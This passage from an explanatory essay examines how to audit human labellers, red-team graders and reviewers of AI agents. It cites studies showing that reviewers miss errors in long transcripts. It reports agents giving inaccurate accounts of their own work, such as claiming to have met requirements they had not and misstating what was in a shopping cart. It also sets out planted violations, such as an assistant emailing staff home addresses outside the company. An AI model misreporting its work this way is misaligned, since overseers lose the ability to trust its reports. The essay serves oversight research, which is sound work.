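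To plant the flaws, the auditor takes 50 pairs in which one response looks better and adds a serious error near the end of that response. Ten people see each altered pair and ten others see the original, which uses 500 of the ordinary labels. Suppose that 75% choose the better-looking response when it is sound, and that a reference group told to read everything chooses it only 15% of the time once it contains the error. If the labellers still choose it 45% of the time, the error has lowered their preference by 30 points instead of 60, half the effect it should have had. Each person sees only ten flaws, which is too few to judge individuals, so the result applies only to the workforce as a whole.

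### From a flag to a decision

The three rules together would flag about 1.5% of careful people, if their errors are independent. Among 50 careful labellers, the chance of at least one false flag is roughly even. The risk is much greater if the repeated pairs are hard. Suppose 5 of the 50 choose at random and the other 45 are careful but repeat only 75% of their choices. The repeated-pairs rule would then flag about 5 people who choose at random and 10 careful people, so two thirds of the flags would be wrong.

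A flag should therefore start a review, as Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend. The auditor can first look for faults in the timing data and compare the labeller's results with those of others who judged the same pairs. If these checks don't explain the flag, the auditor can ask the labeller about one or two recent pairs, starting with what the responses said. If the labeller misunderstood the guidelines, the auditor should provide better instructions, and the labeller can then relabel the affected pairs.

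If the explanation is still unclear, a supervised retest on new pairs can show whether the person reads and judges well unaided. Only a failed retest, or strong evidence from several checks, would justify dismissing someone. In the meantime, the company can set aside the flagged person's 200 labels, which are 2% of the total, and pay another labeller $100 to redo them.

If the planted flaws show that half the workforce ignores endings, replacing a few people won't solve the problem. The company could show shorter responses, or raise the pay per pair so that reading to the end doesn't lower hourly earnings. It could also keep asking about late passages after the audit, to encourage people to read them.

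## Auditing red-team review and the review of agents' work

A preference labeller can judge hundreds of short pairs in a week, which gives an auditor plenty of data on each person. Red-team reviewers and people who check an AI agent's work judge fewer items, and each can be very long. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of AI agents that search for information, averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens. If most of that were ordinary English, reading it at an average speed would take more than three hours.

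Mistakes also do more harm in red-team review. One careless label has little effect on a reward model trained on thousands, but a reviewer who misses one working attack may leave a weakness in a product. Reviewers often have to grade how severe a violation is, which can require knowledge of chemistry or law, and some of what they read is distressing. Their work is easier to audit in one respect, because questions such as whether an agent emailed a private file to a stranger usually have a right answer. An auditor can therefore plant a violation and check which reviewers find it.

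### How people grade red-team transcripts

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project at Anthropic in which 324 crowd workers made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to behave badly. The workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. For 1,000 of the transcripts, three other people then rated the worker's success on the same scale.

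Agreement was low, even though most of the conversations had no more than four turns. Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.32 for the attacker and the three reviewers together. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. The reviewers had to judge how successfully the attacker had made the assistant "say something bad", so two people could read every word and still disagree about what counted as bad.

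Measures like kappa matter here because violations are rare. If two reviewers each flag 5% of transcripts at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them, nearly always because neither flagged the transcript. Kappa is the reviewers' agreement above chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two reviewers with the same 5% flag rate agree on 97% of transcripts, their kappa is (97 − 90.5)/(100 − 90.5), or about 0.68.

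Recent studies with more specific questions report higher agreement. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators checked 216 records of computer-use agents against a safety criterion written for each case, and agreed on 210. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), three annotators judged whether agents had completed harmful tasks, without seeing the AI judges' verdicts. Their pairwise agreement was 93.8%, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. These studies used different material than Ganguli and colleagues did, so clearer criteria may not fully explain the higher agreement.

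Much of the remaining disagreement is about where to set the cut-off. In *RedVox* (2026), pairs of native speakers graded the safety of speech models' answers in five languages. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, rose from 0.65 to 0.78 when the researchers merged "controversial" answers with unsafe ones. In *Anecdoctoring* (2025), agreement was 0.96 on a US sample but 0.65 on an Indian one, where one of the two coders was much stricter. Moving the cut-off for a successful attack from 4 to 3 raised kappa to 0.985. The samples were small and the researchers had already seen the disagreement, but the result suggests that the two coders ranked the responses almost identically, so their low initial agreement was probably not a sign of carelessness.

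The choice of cut-off can also change a study's main result. Wan and colleagues applied two cut-offs to the same 1-to-5 scores from an AI judge. The attack success rate was 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more, and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5.

High agreement between graders does not necessarily mean that they read closely. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports kappas from 0.64 to 1.00, with perfect agreement about which responses were refusals. But software had flagged the refusals before people verified them, so two graders who accepted every flag without reading the responses would also have agreed perfectly.

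For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build and use red-teaming datasets. Some described models that refused at first and then gave a harmful answer in the same output. Others were unsure whether made-up bomb instructions should count as a successful attack. One had run a competition with more than two million chats, too many for people to read.

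Software therefore does most of the grading, though it is an imperfect substitute for people. In a joint test of agents described by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), AI judges frequently disagreed with human annotators. The contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) used automatic judges and let attackers appeal, first to a stronger model and then to a person. Appeals can correct only successful attacks that were wrongly marked as failures, because attackers have no reason to contest a success they didn't earn. The organisers found some of these false successes by examining a subset of the submissions themselves.

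### Locating the mistake in a long record

People agree fairly well about whether an agent failed, but much less about where its run went wrong. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators judged whether three computer-use agents had completed their tasks, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.88. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 22 computer science students to search records averaging 156 steps for the earliest decisive error that the agents never repaired. When two students annotated the same record, they chose exactly the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time.

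Careful readers could easily differ on which step caused an agent's failure. In one record, an agent planning a trip mistook nightly hotel prices for the cost of a two-night stay. The error spread through later plans and checks, and the agent missed it even while correcting a separate mistake in the budget. A reader has to trace the wrong total back through dozens of steps to find where it began. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) used three annotators per run and dropped from its benchmark the 24 of 110 coding runs in which no two annotators chose the same step.

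Reviewing agents' work is also slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators each spent 23 to 31 hours on a set of failure logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Researchers now often have a model read the logs first. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a model drafted labels with supporting evidence, then two people reviewed each failed run and settled the labels. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94.

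The draft may have helped both people find the right answer, or both may have accepted the same wrong one. *TRAJDEBUG* reports how often the models' suggestions matched the final labels, but either explanation could also produce a match. An auditor could put a wrong suggestion into some drafts and count how many reviewers correct it, as the spacecraft experiments did with wrong diagnoses.

### Checking a computer-use agent

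There seems to be no published study that traces how red-team graders read a transcript. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people checking agents' work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Its basic record lists the agent's plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots.

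In the first study, people ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Another participant read in the record that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed two. Most participants found the record too long and repetitive to review comfortably.

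The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linked to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary was used for a different set of tasks, so some of the difference may be due to errors that were easier to catch.

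Participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did worst. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan, such as opening a staff directory and filtering the names, and still misread the page. Others trusted an answer because it came with evidence, although some of them hadn't opened all the screenshots. But people also struggled without the steps. They returned to the full record eight times with the checklist, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the text.

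In the third study, the researchers linked a checklist to the full record and compared this interface with the basic one. Each participant judged two correct and two wrong answers with each interface. The published percentages and averages imply the counts in the table.

| | Basic record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
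| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because people wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers. They missed as many errors as before and were more confident about the ones they missed. With so few people, the confidence intervals are wide, and the one for the difference in time includes zero. The design of the checklist may explain the extra confidence. It was based on the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met.

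### What developers inspect and what they skip

Most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through when approving single commands, but such approvals are only part of overseeing a coding agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the same company, about the other parts.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must not delete, agreed on a plan with it and split the work into small tasks. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. Afterwards they reviewed the changed code, and how closely they did so depended on what the code was for. One developer whose code had to fit into a larger system read and approved every line, while another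 was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts in these reviews. The faults in the last column of the table are illustrations, not cases from the interviews.

| Shortcut | What the developer looks at | A fault that could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the plan | The plan agreed with the agent | The agent departs from the plan |
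| Trusting passing tests | The test results | A defect that the tests don't cover |
| Skimming | Summaries, function names and lists of changes | One wrong condition in a familiar-looking function |
| Deferring to the agent in unfamiliar areas | Whether the code seems plausible, or whether a second agent agrees | Misuse of a library that the developer doesn't know |

Reading test results first is a sensible shortcut because it is quick, but several developers recognised that it works only if the tests are good. Each correction also creates more to review, because developers who asked an agent to fix something felt they had to check all the code again in case the agent had changed other parts.

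The interviews can't show how often developers take each shortcut, because nobody logged what the developers opened. The developers also described how they work in general, and Ericsson and Simon considered such accounts less reliable than reports on a particular item. These developers mostly delegated small tasks, so people who oversee longer runs may behave differently.

### Extra time on code labelled as AI-generated

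Eye tracking shows more directly how people review code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the original code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. They rotated the labels so that each passage was labelled for only some of the reviewers.

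Reviewers looked longer at labelled passages of code. The difference was negligible for passages that took less than 20 seconds to review, but it reached 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line passage. The average length of their eye movements barely changed. Khojah and colleagues interpret shorter movements as more detailed reading, and conclude that the label made people spend more time without making them more thorough. Many participants, however, had said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

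Those participants may have been right. Someone who reads a passage twice can make eye movements of the same length both times, and may find the bug on the second reading. The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 reviewers used that prompt. Some looked back and forth between the two, checking the code against the prompt as a standard. The researchers had planted faults in every file but did not score whether reviewers found them, so the study can't show whether the extra time was useful.

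### An audit for long transcripts

This audit combines methods that researchers have mostly tried separately, and nobody has tested the combination. It starts by logging how long each turn (one message or one action by an agent) was on the reviewer's screen and whether the reviewer opened any attached file, screenshot or tool output. The turn's text should stay visible, because hiding it would change how people read.

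Before the review, an expert lists the turns a reviewer needs to see to grade the transcript correctly. The reviewer's verification sampling score is the share of these turns they open. For a transcript with no violation, the list includes every turn in which the model wrote or did something, because a reviewer has to look at all of them to conclude that nothing went wrong.

The auditor then plants violations at several points in a transcript. For example, the auditor can make three altered versions of the same harmless transcript, with the violation near the start, in the middle or near the end, and show each reviewer only one. The later turns must stay consistent with the change. An agent that deletes a folder at turn 30 can't open it at turn 45, so a sent message is easier to plant than a deletion.

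Suppose that 12 reviewers each see 10 altered transcripts among 200, and each transcript takes 25 minutes. Each person then spends about 83 hours reviewing, including about four on the altered transcripts. The group sees 40 violations at each depth. If they catch 34 near the start (85%) and 24 in the middle (60%), the difference is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 19. This would be good evidence that the group as a whole reads the middle less closely.

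A second reviewer should grade some of the transcripts without seeing the first grade or any AI draft. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* did this for 30% of the runs of three agents, and a third person resolved disagreements. A company could also prioritise transcripts on which automated evaluators disagree. Wan and colleagues' eight evaluators disagreed on only 112 of 1,040 responses, but those included 39 of the 48 successful attacks that a human annotator had identified. The company would still need to review a random sample of the other transcripts, because all the evaluators may overlook the same kind of harm.

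Reviewers must also point to the passage that decided their grade. If they found no violation, they can point to the turn where the model came closest to one. The disagreement in *LongRCA Bench* is a reason not to require an exact match. The auditor can accept any turn the expert listed as showing the violation, and have someone read other choices before marking them wrong. A correct pointer shows that the reviewer located the passage, though they may have picked it after choosing the grade.

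Reviewers need a way to decline a transcript. Ganguli and colleagues showed their reviewers a preview of harmful text, let them skip the conversation, and surveyed their well-being. An auditor should record a skipped transcript separately from a missed violation and give the transcript to another reviewer, or the most disturbing attacks may never be graded. Reviewers should also be able to answer "cannot judge". One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that only professionals could assess instructions for making poison gas, but none of the 22 practitioners in that study had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming.

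The same audit can cover developers who review an agent's code. Auditors can plant problems that developers' shortcuts would miss, such as a departure from the agreed plan or a defect that passes every test.

### One 60-turn transcript

Suppose a company is testing an office assistant that can search files and send email. A tester posing as a colleague tries to get employees' home addresses. The transcript has 60 turns of about 100 words each, so it takes about 25 minutes to read at an average speed and about 7.5 minutes even at 800 words a minute.

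In the original run, the assistant refused throughout. The auditor changes turns 41 and 42 so that the assistant exports a staff list and emails it to someone outside the company, but leaves the assistant's last refusal, at turn 58, unchanged. The guidelines give a grade of 0 if no private data got out, 2 if it reached an unauthorised colleague and 4 if it left the company, so the correct grade for the edited run is 4.

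The expert lists four necessary turns:

- Turn 3 shows the company's rule that only verified personnel staff may receive addresses.
- At turn 23, the tester claims to work in personnel but offers no proof.
- Turn 41 contains the exported file, which includes home addresses.
- Turn 42 shows the outside email address.

Four reviewers grade the transcript without seeing one another's answers.

| Reviewer | Time | Necessary turns opened | Grade | Passage chosen |
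|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 6 minutes | 2 of 4 | 0 | Turn 58 |
| David | 24 minutes | 4 of 4 | 2 | Turn 42 |
| Elif | 27 minutes | 4 of 4 | 0 | Turn 58 |
| Farid | 11 minutes | 4 of 4 | 4 | Turn 42 |

According to her log, Carla opened only turns 1 to 25 and 50 to 60 of the transcript, so the violation never appeared on her screen. Even at 800 words a minute, she could have read only 80% of the transcript in the time she spent on it. She probably read the beginning, skipped to the end and took the final refusal as the outcome.

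David found the right passage but gave it too low a grade. He may have mistaken the outside address for a colleague's, or misunderstood the scale.

Farid stopped reading at turn 42, after finding a violation that earned the highest grade. The short time he spent is no reason to doubt the grade, but if there had been a second violation at turn 50, he would have missed it. If the company wants a list of every weakness, it has to tell reviewers to keep reading after they find a violation like this.

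The auditor needs to question Elif, because she displayed every turn long enough to read it and still saw no violation. Soon after the verdict, the auditor can ask her what the assistant did after the tester claimed to work in personnel. If she doesn't mention the email, she may have looked at turn 42 without taking it in, or forgotten it. If she describes it correctly, she may have thought the tester's claim justified sending the list.

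If David reviewed Carla's transcript second, their grades would differ, and a third person could go straight to turn 42 instead of rereading 6,000 words. If Elif did, she and Carla would agree on both the grade and the passage. The company would then record a failed attack, and only the auditor, who planted the email, would know that both reviewers had missed it.
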